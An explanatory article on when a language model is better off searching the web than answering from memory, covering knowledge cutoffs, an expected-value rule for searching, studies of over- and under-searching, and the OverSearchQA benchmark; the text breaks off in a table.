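# When a language model should look something up instead of answering from memory

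## What happens when a model looks something up?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, and afterwards it can answer many questions without looking anything up. Most assistants can also search the web, so for each question they can either answer from what the model learned in training or fetch fresh pages first. An unnecessary search takes time and money and may turn up a page that is wrong, while an answer from training may be out of date.

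### What a model holds in memory

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces. Any fact the model can recall without outside help is stored in those numbers, so researchers call this store parametric memory, or simply memory. It stops changing when training ends. In their survey of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that this memory may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that some things never get into it, such as a client's private files.

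The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data hold little or nothing. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1 that date is June 2026. Anthropic released the model on September 1, 2026 and will not retire it before September 1, 2027, when its cutoff will be at least fourteen months in the past. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the launch of its successor, Fable 5.2, to November 9, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for it.

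A model's memory holds nothing about events after its cutoff, because its training data was gathered before they happened. Developers can tell the model about a few such events by hand. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff at the end of May 2026, but its standing instructions in Anthropic's apps include a paragraph about the suspension of two other Claude models that June (Anthropic, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026). According to the paragraph, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". The model has to get other recent news from the user or from a search.

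A model's knowledge can decline in stages, starting well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose events that a model could hardly guess in advance, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer, and looked for dates at which a model's average dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits only the second drop. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, nearly a year before OpenAI's stated cutoff. It declined only 32% of the questions about later events and answered the rest with little or no information about them. Asking the model for its cutoff would not have revealed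 the drop, because it gave September 2021.

Outdated memory does the most harm when a question doesn't seem to be about news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. Its answer used older, laxer American standards, omitted a European limit from February 2024, and gave no indication that the information might be out of date.

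However, a model that scores low after the cutoff may still contain the answers, because developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that responded that it had no information about events from November 2023 onward. When the prompt hinted that the model's cutoff fell in that month, it gave information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15.

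A model may also fail to recall facts from well before its cutoff, especially rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that a model's accuracy depended on that count. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports that a version of GPT-3 failed most questions about little-known subjects, but did considerably better when given text from outside the model.

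Current models store far more facts, and the difficulty has shifted to recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and let it complete the rest. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked plain questions in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first.

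Popularity accounted for much of the difference. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. More reasoning can therefore sometimes replace a search for an older fact that the model has stored but struggles to recall, but it cannot replace a search for last week's news, which the model has not stored.

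A model answering from memory can also leave out part of the answer without the user being able to tell. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. The three best of 32 models gave at least one documented answer, and no wrong one, more than 97% of the time, but they gave both answers only about half the time. The study kept only questions whose answers could be confirmed in authoritative public sources, so models would probably do worse on obscure facts.

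### One search, step by step

A language model produces text and cannot open a web page by itself, but it can write a request in an agreed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the model writes a query inside a search tag. The software then pauses the model, runs the query, inserts the results into the text so far and lets the model continue. The function the model calls in this way is a search tool. Retrieval is the wider term for fetching text from outside the model, whether from the web or from a fixed collection such as a company's manuals, and placing it in the model's input.

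Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, gives an example in which a model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model first writes that it will search, then writes a request that names the tool and contains the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the query and return the title, address and content of Shannon's Wikipedia article, along with the date it was last updated. These results enter the context window, the text that the model can take into account at that moment, so its next words depend on both the results and the user's question. The search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model would have to search again in a new conversation.

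The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a citation with a link and an extract of up to 150 characters. The extract in the example includes the date but ends before Petoskey, so a reader who wants to check the town has to open the article.

If the first results fall short, the model can write another query. Anthropic says that a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things usually takes ten or more. Developers can set a maximum number of searches. Search results count as input, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. This example uses 6,039 input tokens with only one search. In newer versions of the tool, the model can write a short program to filter the results before they enter the context window.

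### Answer, search, ask or decline

Shannon's birth date is a better example of how a search works than of why a model would search, because it is a settled fact, and according to the same documentation Claude normally answers questions about such facts directly. Searching is one of four actions available to a model with a search tool, and the right one depends on where the missing information is.

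If someone asks how many minutes there are in three hours, the model should answer from memory. If they ask about tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, it should search, since the forecast is public and changes daily. If they ask "What time does my train leave?", the model should ask which train they mean, because the timetable may be online but only the user can say which train it is. And if they ask what a long-dead great-grandfather was thinking on his wedding day, and no letter or diary survives, the model should decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Research papers usually call deliberately giving no answer "abstention". The model can also take these actions in sequence, such as asking which train the user means and then looking up the departure time.

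Some research on this choice leaves out search. In *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), models choose between answering, asking for clarification and abstaining, and are told not to assume they can search. *PassiveQA* (2026) uses the same three actions and distinguishes asking from abstaining largely by whether the missing information is recoverable. A search tool makes more information recoverable. For example, a model should decline the question about Lisbon's weather unless it has a search tool, which would let it find the answer in seconds.

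### Where the decision sits

Tang and colleagues distinguish systems in which the designer sets the retrieval steps in advance from those in which the model controls them as it runs.

In the simplest design, the system retrieves for every question. Software searches with the user's question as the query and adds the top few results to the model's input before the model begins to write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this "always-on" strategy as simple to engineer but potentially bad for both efficiency and accuracy, because the system adds passages whether or not the question needs them. The system also searches only once, so it can't try a better query if the first one was poor.

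Other systems use a separate gate to decide, before the model answers, whether to look something up. The gate may be a small classifier, a program that sorts questions into groups. Adaptive-RAG, which Tang and colleagues cover, has three groups: questions to answer directly, questions that need one retrieval, and questions that need several rounds. Such a gate saves searches on easy questions, but it has to decide before the system has retrieved any evidence. Its errors are also hard to spot because, as Tang and colleagues observe, checking whether a decision was wrong requires running the option the system did not choose.

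In the remaining design, the model itself decides, as it reasons, whether to search. Anthropic's search tool works this way. Suppose a user asks who coaches the team that won last night's cup final. An always-on system searches once with those words, which is enough only if the results happen to cover both the match and the coach. A gate might route the question to several rounds of retrieval. A model that controls its own searches can look up the winner first, then use the team's name to search for its coach. Tang and colleagues point out that repeated searching is not enough to put a system in this class, since a designer can program a loop in advance; the model must be able to change course in response to what it finds. They add that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

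### From a fixed step to a learned one

Lewis and colleagues introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They joined a text-writing model to a searchable outside memory and showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing that memory. Retrieval was a fixed step in their design. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes later systems in which the model decides whether to search. Toolformer learned from text that contained tool calls, including calls to a Wikipedia search engine. Self-RAG learned to write special markers that request retrieval and assess the results. Both systems learned from examples of the desired behaviour, whereas Search-R1 and similar systems use reinforcement learning to learn from the outcomes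 of their own searches.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For a search model, one attempt, called a rollout, includes the question, any queries and their results, and the final answer. The simplest reward depends only on whether that answer is right.

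## When is a search worth its cost, and how can one tell whether it was needed?

A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right scores a right answer after ten searches the same as one from memory, and a wrong answer the same as no answer. Users and developers care about both differences, because searches cost money and take time, and a confident error usually does more harm than an "I don't know". An expected-value calculation accounts for both by giving each outcome a number of points and working out how many points each action earns on average.

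### The expected-value rule

Suppose a right answer earns g points, a wrong answer loses l points, a search costs c points and declining earns nothing. Let p_memory be the chance that the model is right if it answers from memory, and p_search the chance that it is right if it searches first. The average scores are:

- answering from memory: p_memory × g − (1 − p_memory) × l
- searching, then answering: p_search × g − (1 − p_search) × l − c
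- declining: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that searching is better than answering from memory when (p_search − p_memory)(g + l) > c. The difference in probability is multiplied by g + l because turning a wrong answer into a right one gains g and avoids losing l. Comparing the first line with zero shows that answering from memory is better than declining when p_memory > l/(g + l).

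Suppose a right answer earns 1 point (g = 1), a wrong answer loses 2 (l = 2), declining scores 0, and a search deducts 0.1 (c = 0.1). The model should then answer from memory rather than decline only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right, and search rather than answer from memory only if searching raises its chance of being right by more than 3.3 percentage points.

| Chance of being right from memory | Chance of being right after a search | Score from memory | Score with search | Score for declining |
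|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | **0.85** | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | −0.80 | **0.39** | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.80 | −0.30 | **0** |

The first row could be the year a famous film came out. Searching helps, but too little to be worth doing. The second could be the name of a small town's mayor. Here searching is better than declining, and declining is better than answering from memory. In the third row, searching also helps a lot, but the model would still be wrong too often, so it should decline.

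In the third row, the model has to answer once it has searched. Searching becomes more attractive if the model can recognise a failed search and decline to answer. If the search turns up the answer 60% of the time and the model declines the other 40%, its average score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, the best available.

*ToolGate* (2026), a study of models that call image-analysis tools, traces the idea behind the rule to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, which holds that one should seek evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) states a version for language models, in which a model should call a tool only if the rise in its chance of a right answer exceeds the extra cost of the call, scaled by the reward for being right.

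That version has no penalty for wrong answers. With l = 0 in the example above, a search has to raise the chance of a right answer by 10 points instead of 3.3 to be worthwhile, and declining to answer is never better than guessing. A developer who leaves out the penalty therefore rewards the system for searching less and guessing more.

### What a search costs

The fee is the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the usual price of the tokens in the results. Developers can pay for the same text several times, because it counts again in further searches and in later turns of the conversation.

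A search also delays the answer, because the model has to wait for the results and then process more text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found in 2022 that adding a retrieved paragraph to the question almost doubled one small model's response time. Searching also carries two risks that are harder to measure. A query can reveal sensitive data, and the results can include malicious text (Lin, Chen and colleagues, *AdaSearch*, 2025).

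Answering from memory also has a cost, since a model may reason at length before it answers. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models used about twice as many reasoning tokens on facts they did not know as on facts they knew. In every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. The c in the rule should therefore be the cost of searching minus the cost of answering from memory, which may be small for an unknown fact.

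Distracting text lowers p_search, sometimes below p_memory, in which case answering from memory is better even if searching is free. *When Not to Trust Language Models* measured this effect with a version of GPT-3 and one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question. Retrieval corrected a wrong answer on 17% of all questions but turned a right answer wrong on 10%. For that 10%, the paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

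Searching can also make newer models' answers worse. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people, products and other entities that users had mentioned in real chats, first without a search tool and then with a search required. An AI judge checked the factual claims. Searching improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that had been poor or middling, but worsened 32% of the 150 that had already been good.

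*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every page that supported the right answer from a fixed document collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading pages. Without searching, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched this collection, the average fell to 6.2%. A model that discounted the useless results and fell back on its memory would have lost little. The real web is rarely this unhelpful, but the drop shows that a failed search can make a model miss a question it could have answered from memory.

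### Which questions favour searching

The classic evidence on rare subjects comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects that range from famous to obscure. The study measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 answered 19% of the questions correctly from memory, and a model with 6 billion parameters did almost as well. With retrieved text, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions. On popular subjects, GPT-3's memory was as good as retrieval or better.

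The study turned this into a simple search trigger, the signal that starts a search. The system retrieved text only if the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which was set separately for each type of question, such as birthplaces or film directors. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any system that always or never used outside text, and the method cut the fees for using GPT-3 by up to half. These models are now outdated, but rarity still matters. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking questions in both Arabic and English. Depending on the model and the language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts with the most popular subjects, the unknown share was at least 58% for every model.

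Facts that change need a different trigger, because even popular facts can become outdated. A model may have learned the name of a famous company's chief executive from thousands of documents, but the company may have replaced that person last week. With a trigger based on page views, the model would still answer from memory. The replacement lowers p_memory without any change in the model, so the trigger has to depend on how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date.

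High stakes make searching more worthwhile, even when memory is good. In the first row of the table, memory is right 95% of the time and searching 97%. If the question is about a dose of medicine and a wrong answer now loses 20 points, answering from memory scores −0.05 and searching scores 0.27. The improvement in accuracy needed to justify a search falls from 3.3 percentage points to about half a point. Without a search tool, the model should decline to answer, even though it is 95% likely to be right.

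*To Call or Not to Call* compared four policies on the same 500 descriptions, which helps show how much a model could gain in practice from better choices about when to search. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the brackets give the share of cases in which the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
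| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

For GPT-5.5, searching every time added almost nothing, because it harmed answers about as much as it improved them. Searching only where it helped would have added 0.09. Mistral's model never searched and missed a large gain. The last column is an upper limit that no real system could reach, since it comes from choosing the better of two answers after seeing both. Some of that advantage is luck, because two answers to the same question can differ in quality by chance.

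If a developer allows only a fixed number of searches, the model should rank questions by the expected gain from searching and look up those at the top. The models in the study did this badly and often exceeded the limit.

### Searched and needed

Average scores can hide bad decisions about when to search. A model that searches for everything may score well even though a quarter of its searches are unnecessary, while one that rarely searches may look efficient but get many answers wrong. To distinguish these failures, researchers compare whether the model searched with whether it needed to.

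| | The model searched | The model did not search |
|---|---|---|
| **Search needed** | Justified search | Under-searching |
| **Search not needed** | Over-searching | Justified answer from memory |

*AdaSearch* provides figures for this table from a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. Search-R1 searched on every question, so the right-hand column was empty. It needed the search for 72.4% of the questions and could have answered the other 27.6% from memory. A model trained without a search tool never searched unnecessarily, but it answered 72.4% of the questions from memory when it needed a search. Search-R1 answered more questions correctly (39.4% against 27.6%), although it was no more selective about when to search.

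Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used the same table to test commercial products. They asked 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts, which should not need a search, and 200 about details in news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, which should need one. They did not label the questions separately for each model. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and none of the others.

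*To Call or Not to Call* distinguishes need (the model's answer without the tool is not good enough) from utility (how much the tool changes the score). A model may need help with a question that no web page answers. The right action is then to decline, since a search would be useless, but an answer from memory would still count as under-searching in the two-by-two table. Need is still the more common label because it depends only on the model and the question, while measuring utility also requires running the search.

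### Labelling need by repeated attempts

To tell whether a search was needed, researchers remove the search tool and have the model answer the question again, because an ordinary run shows only the result of the model's choice to search or answer from memory.

One attempt is a poor test of whether a model can answer a question from memory, because its output is partly random. A model that is right 40% of the time will appear not to need a search in about two runs out of five. *AdaSearch* therefore samples several answers from memory, checks each against the reference answer and calculates the share that are right. It labels the question "search not needed" if that share reaches a set threshold and "search needed" otherwise.

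More attempts make labels more consistent, but one is usually enough to identify a fact the model doesn't know. Aijaz and colleagues made eight attempts per fact and called it known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. When they repeated the procedure with new attempts, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. Of the facts labelled unknown after one attempt, 91–97% had the same label after all eight. Telling known facts from weak ones took at least four attempts. A researcher can therefore try every question once and make further attempts only at those the model may know. This reduced the labelling work by half or more.

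Weak facts matter most to the expected-value rule, and a fixed threshold can mislabel them. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time from memory and 83% of the time after a search. A threshold of one half would label the search "not needed", but under the points used earlier, answering from memory scores −0.20 and searching scores 0.39. The right threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake and on how good the search is, and counting right answers from memory doesn't measure either.

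The method for checking answers also changes the labels. A strict rule requires an answer to match the reference exactly, so "the city of Paris" fails if the reference is "Paris". A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. *Search-G1* (2026) found that switching from the strict rule to the looser one marked a further 6.9% of Natural Questions, a standard question set, as answerable from memory.

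Researchers cannot simply reuse one model's labels for another. *AdaSearch* warns that its decision scores are comparable only between systems built from the same base model, and even training the same model can change what it can reliably answer from memory. Aijaz and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to lack the same facts but differed much more in the facts they knew. When one model did not know a fact, a model from another family did not know it either in 76–99% of cases. "Search needed" labels for obscure facts may therefore carry over fairly well, but "search not needed" labels have to be made again for each model.

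### Lucky guesses and memorised tests

A right answer without a search does not prove that the model knew it. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a 64% chance of being right in at least four of eight attempts, which is enough to pass a threshold of one half. More attempts and a higher threshold would expose random guessing, but not an educated guess that the model repeats every time. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models could often guess a person's nationality from their name, and tended to give the most common answer when a question had few plausible ones, such as "red" for a colour.

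Guessing weakened the test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan too. Without a search tool, their five models declined many of the news questions but were right on 69–79% of those they answered, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among the four options. For example, one question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi, and a model can work out a likely answer from the price alone. The wording was also a problem, because more than half of the news questions contained a clue such as "2025" or "recent", while only one of the other 200 did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a clue and 82% of those without, so part of its good result may reflect sensitivity to dates rather than awareness of what it knows.

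Memorised benchmarks distort the labels on a larger scale. Most studies of search use public question sets that are several years old, and the questions and answers may have entered the training data of newer models. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, started with 4,125 questions from five such sets and removed the 256 that their search agent had answered without searching, 182 of which came from PopQA. Without retrieval, DeepSeek still answered 36.65% of the remaining 3,869 questions correctly, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%.

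The paper concludes that DeepSeek's training data overlaps substantially with the tests. Broader knowledge could explain some of the gap, because the answers come from Wikipedia, which is probably in any large model's training data. The explanation affects whether a "search not needed" label holds beyond the test. A model that learned a fact from Wikipedia has probably learned similar facts too, but if it memorised the test question, its success is little evidence that it can answer a user's next obscure question without searching.

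Old questions make it hard to tell how much searching helps. Qwen3-32B's score on these 3,869 questions rose to 31.38% with a search tool. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.24% with one, barely more than DeepSeek scored from memory.

Harder tests still include questions that some models can answer without searching. BrowseComp questions should require long, persistent web searches, but *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts with no tools. This does not prove memorisation, since a model can also reach an answer through broad general knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a test of 335 new questions, each of which depended on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much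 effort for the new questions as for the old ones, so scores probably dropped because the models could no longer rely on memory for help.

Fresh questions give reliable labels until the next generation of models has trained on them. But they all need a search, so they fill only the top row of the two-by-two table. A model that always searches would get a perfect score for its decisions, and the test could not detect over-searching. A complete test also needs questions that the model can answer from memory, and for those it is hard to tell whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

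### Checking each step

So far each question has had one label, but a model may search several times for one question, and only some of those searches may be necessary. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore judged each step separately in *Search Wisely*. They define over-searching as a search step whose answer the model could have worked out from its memory and the earlier steps, and under-searching as a step that skips the search and leads to a wrong answer.

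Researchers tested two systems, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, both built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, on four sets of questions that require several facts in sequence. A second model split each transcript into steps. For every search step, the researchers cut the transcript off just before the query, added a sentence committing the model to answer from its own knowledge, and had it continue without searching. If the new answer matched the one the model had reached by searching, they counted the search as unnecessary. For steps without a search, they compared the model's answer with one from GPT-4o.

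*Search Wisely* found that Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher 20.2%. *AdaSearch* reports almost the same figure for Search-R1, 27.6%, but it counted whole questions rather than individual steps. In *Search Wisely*, steps without a search were wrong 34% of the time for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher, so the same system can search both too much and too little, even within one question.

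These figures depend on how over-searching and under-searching are defined. The over-searching test compares the model's two answers with each other, so a search can count as unnecessary even when both answers are wrong in the same way. The under-searching test counts every error in a step without a search, including reasoning mistakes that no web page would have corrected. It is therefore better to read the 63% as an error rate than as the share of steps in which R1-Searcher should have searched.

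The expected-value rule can also favor a search that turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a model is right on 100 questions 60% of the time from memory and 83% of the time after a search. With the points used earlier, it should search on all 100. A later check would classify about 60 of those searches as waste because the model could have answered correctly without them, but the model could not have identified those 60 in advance. So the 27.7% does not mean that Search-R1 could have skipped that many searches without losing accuracy. To do that, it would have needed to distinguish the steps it was sure of from those where it was about to guess correctly.

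As a rougher check, *Search Wisely* compared the number of searches with the number of linked facts each question required. In one question set, MuSiQue, Search-R1 exceeded that number on 51.2% of the questions and R1-Searcher on 10.6%. Some of the extra searches may have been retries after poor results, which the rule could well justify.

*Search Wisely* attributes both errors to the models' uncertainty about what they know. To test this, the researchers took four smaller versions of Search-R1 and sampled five responses to each question. They measured a response's confidence by the lowest probability the model gave to any token (a word or word fragment) in its search queries. Across the four question sets, the more confident responses were more accurate than the less confident ones in 10 of the 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. The largest gap was about 6 percentage points,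 or about eight answers, on a set of only 125 questions.

The researchers then trained a model with a reward that required both a right answer and confident queries. Compared with the same training without the confidence condition, under-searching fell from 42.0% to 34.7% of the steps without a search, and over-searching from 21.1% to 19.9% of the search steps. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. This supports a link between uncertainty and bad search decisions, though under-searching fell much more than over-searching. The result also depends on how one measures confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, during tasks of up to 50 steps, the confidence models stated in their responses did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

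## What goes wrong when a model searches too much?

Some questions have no answer to find, such as who won an election that has not taken place. A model should decline to answer them, because a search can only use extra resources or turn up something that looks like an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests how a search tool changes the way models handle such questions.

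### Questions that no search can answer

The researchers, from Apple and Duke University, built a set of 1,188 questions called OverSearchQA. Half of them have answers. The other half are unanswerable for one of three reasons:

- **Unknown answer** (146 questions): "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- **False premise** (192 questions): "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- **Missing context** (256 questions): "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state.

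For each kind, the researchers chose the same number of answerable questions with similar content and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. This made it less likely that topic or difficulty caused a difference in results.

Nine models answered every question once from memory and once with a tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. Each search returned three passages, and a model could search up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, counting a request for clarification or a correction of a false premise as declining. On a sample of 100 responses to unanswerable questions, the judge agreed with a human annotator 84 times. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge counted the response as declining and the human did not, so the true rates of declining may be a little lower than reported.

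| Kind of question | Right answers from memory | Right answers with search | Correct declining from memory | Correct declining with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Average | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

The columns for right answers cover the answerable half of each kind, and the columns for declining cover the unanswerable half. The paper reports that search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and cut correct declining by 12.8%, both as relative changes. In percentage points, right answers rose by 13.3 and correct declining fell by 7.0. The 7.0 is probably slightly too high, because correct declining without search averages 54.1% across the three kinds, not the 54.7% in the paper's table.

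Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in correctly declined questions. It declined most of the unanswerable questions from memory but only 27.5% of them with search. The other eight models correctly declined an average of 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, while their right answers rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. Seven of the eight became worse at declining, so the effect is fairly consistent, but for most of these models it is small compared with the benefit of search.

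Questions with missing context were the hardest kind even without search, and models answered more than 70% of them as if nothing were missing. Searching made this worse by supplying context the user had never mentioned. When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama-3.2-3B replied without searching that it needed to know which shooting the user meant. After one search, it named the band on stage during a shooting at an Ohio nightclub in 2004.

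### What a correct response costs

Xie and colleagues combine accuracy and cost in one measure, tokens per correct answer (the paper's name for it is Tokens Per Correctness):

- cost of a question = tokens the model writes + 0.25 × tokens it reads + 500 × number of searches
- tokens per correct answer = total cost of all questions ÷ number of correct responses

A correct response is either a right answer to an answerable question or a refusal to answer an unanswerable one. Input tokens count a quarter as much as output tokens because GPT-4o-mini's input price is a quarter of its output price.

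Suppose a model answers ten questions from memory and gets five right. For each question it writes 200 tokens and reads 100. If a token read counts as a quarter of a token written, each question counts as 225 tokens, and the total per correct answer is 2,250 ÷ 5 = 450. Now suppose the model searches once per question, which counts as 500 tokens, and also writes 300 tokens and reads 900. Each question then counts as 300 + 225 + 500 = 1,025 tokens. The model gets six right, so the total per correct answer rises to 10,250 ÷ 6, or about 1,708. Searching adds 8,000 tokens across the ten questions and produces one more correct answer.

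The weight of 500 does not match the prices in the paper. At $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens. For cheaper models, the measure understates the cost of searching.

Even so, giving the nine models a search tool doubled the average number of tokens per correct answer, from 382 to 765. To count the unnecessary searches, the researchers took the questions that six of the models had handled correctly and removed the searches one by one, starting with the last, to find the smallest number that still led to a correct response. The models had searched 0.62 times per question on average, and 0.36 would have been enough. The paper describes this as 70.5% more searches than necessary, or about one extra search for every four questions. This count,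 like the one in *Search Wisely*, relies on hindsight.

The first few searches brought nearly all the benefit. In a separate test, o4-mini used its built-in search tool while the researchers raised the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Allowing one search raised the share of correct responses from 57.4% to 59.9%, and allowing three raised it to 60.9%. Raising the limit from three to 19 lowered the share to 60.1% and almost doubled the number of tokens used per correct answer, from 4,661 to 9,120. The rate at which the model correctly declined to answer fell from 52.3% without search to 46.3% at the highest limit.

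More reasoning also raised the cost without improving the results much. OpenAI lets developers set o4-mini's reasoning effort to low, medium or high:

| Reasoning effort | Right answers | Correct declining | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1% | 46.6% | 517 |
| Medium | 74.3% | 46.2% | 1,003 |
| High | 74.6% | 45.4% | 1,492 |

The accuracy changes amount to about three more right answers and seven fewer correct refusals, each out of 594 questions. The token-based measure nearly tripled, but this does not prove that the model searched more. The measure counts every token the model writes, and a higher setting makes it write more reasoning. The paper does not separate the effect of extra reasoning from that of extra searching.

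o4-mini-deep-research, a version that searches at length before it writes a report, used about 38,900 tokens per correct answer, 38 times as many as o4-mini with the standard search tool. It gave more right answers than GPT-4o-mini or the ordinary o4-mini, but correctly declined to answer less often than either. Most models used the most tokens when they answered an unanswerable question, because they kept searching for something that did not exist.

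### Why an empty search leads to another

A person who finds no winner for the 2030 World Cup will usually conclude that the tournament has not taken place. Xie and colleagues suggest that models have trouble drawing such conclusions because encyclopedias and websites rarely say that something is unknowable or that a question makes no sense. A search for an answer that cannot be found therefore returns much the same results as a badly worded search for one that can, and the model may treat the failure as a sign that it should keep searching. Training that rewards only the final answer adds to the problem because it gives the model no incentive to stop.

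To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Depending on the model, 13% to 22% of the documents contained a sign that the question was flawed or had no known answer. The researchers call these documents "negative evidence" and call documents that seem to support an answer "positive evidence". They then grouped the questions by the balance of negative and positive evidence.

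| Evidence retrieved | Correct declining across six models |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as much positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The pattern is strong and holds for every model, but it comes from comparing different questions. Pages that say "nobody knows" are probably more common for famous puzzles, which a model might decline to answer anyway. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the difference the documents caused.

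A search can also make an answer worse by turning up a speculative claim that the model then repeats. Asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 replied from memory that no one had ever shown that the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts identify with Atlantis, as the most promising location.

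The choice of document collection affected cost much more than accuracy. Six models answered the same questions with four different sources:

| Source | Right answers | Correct declining | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
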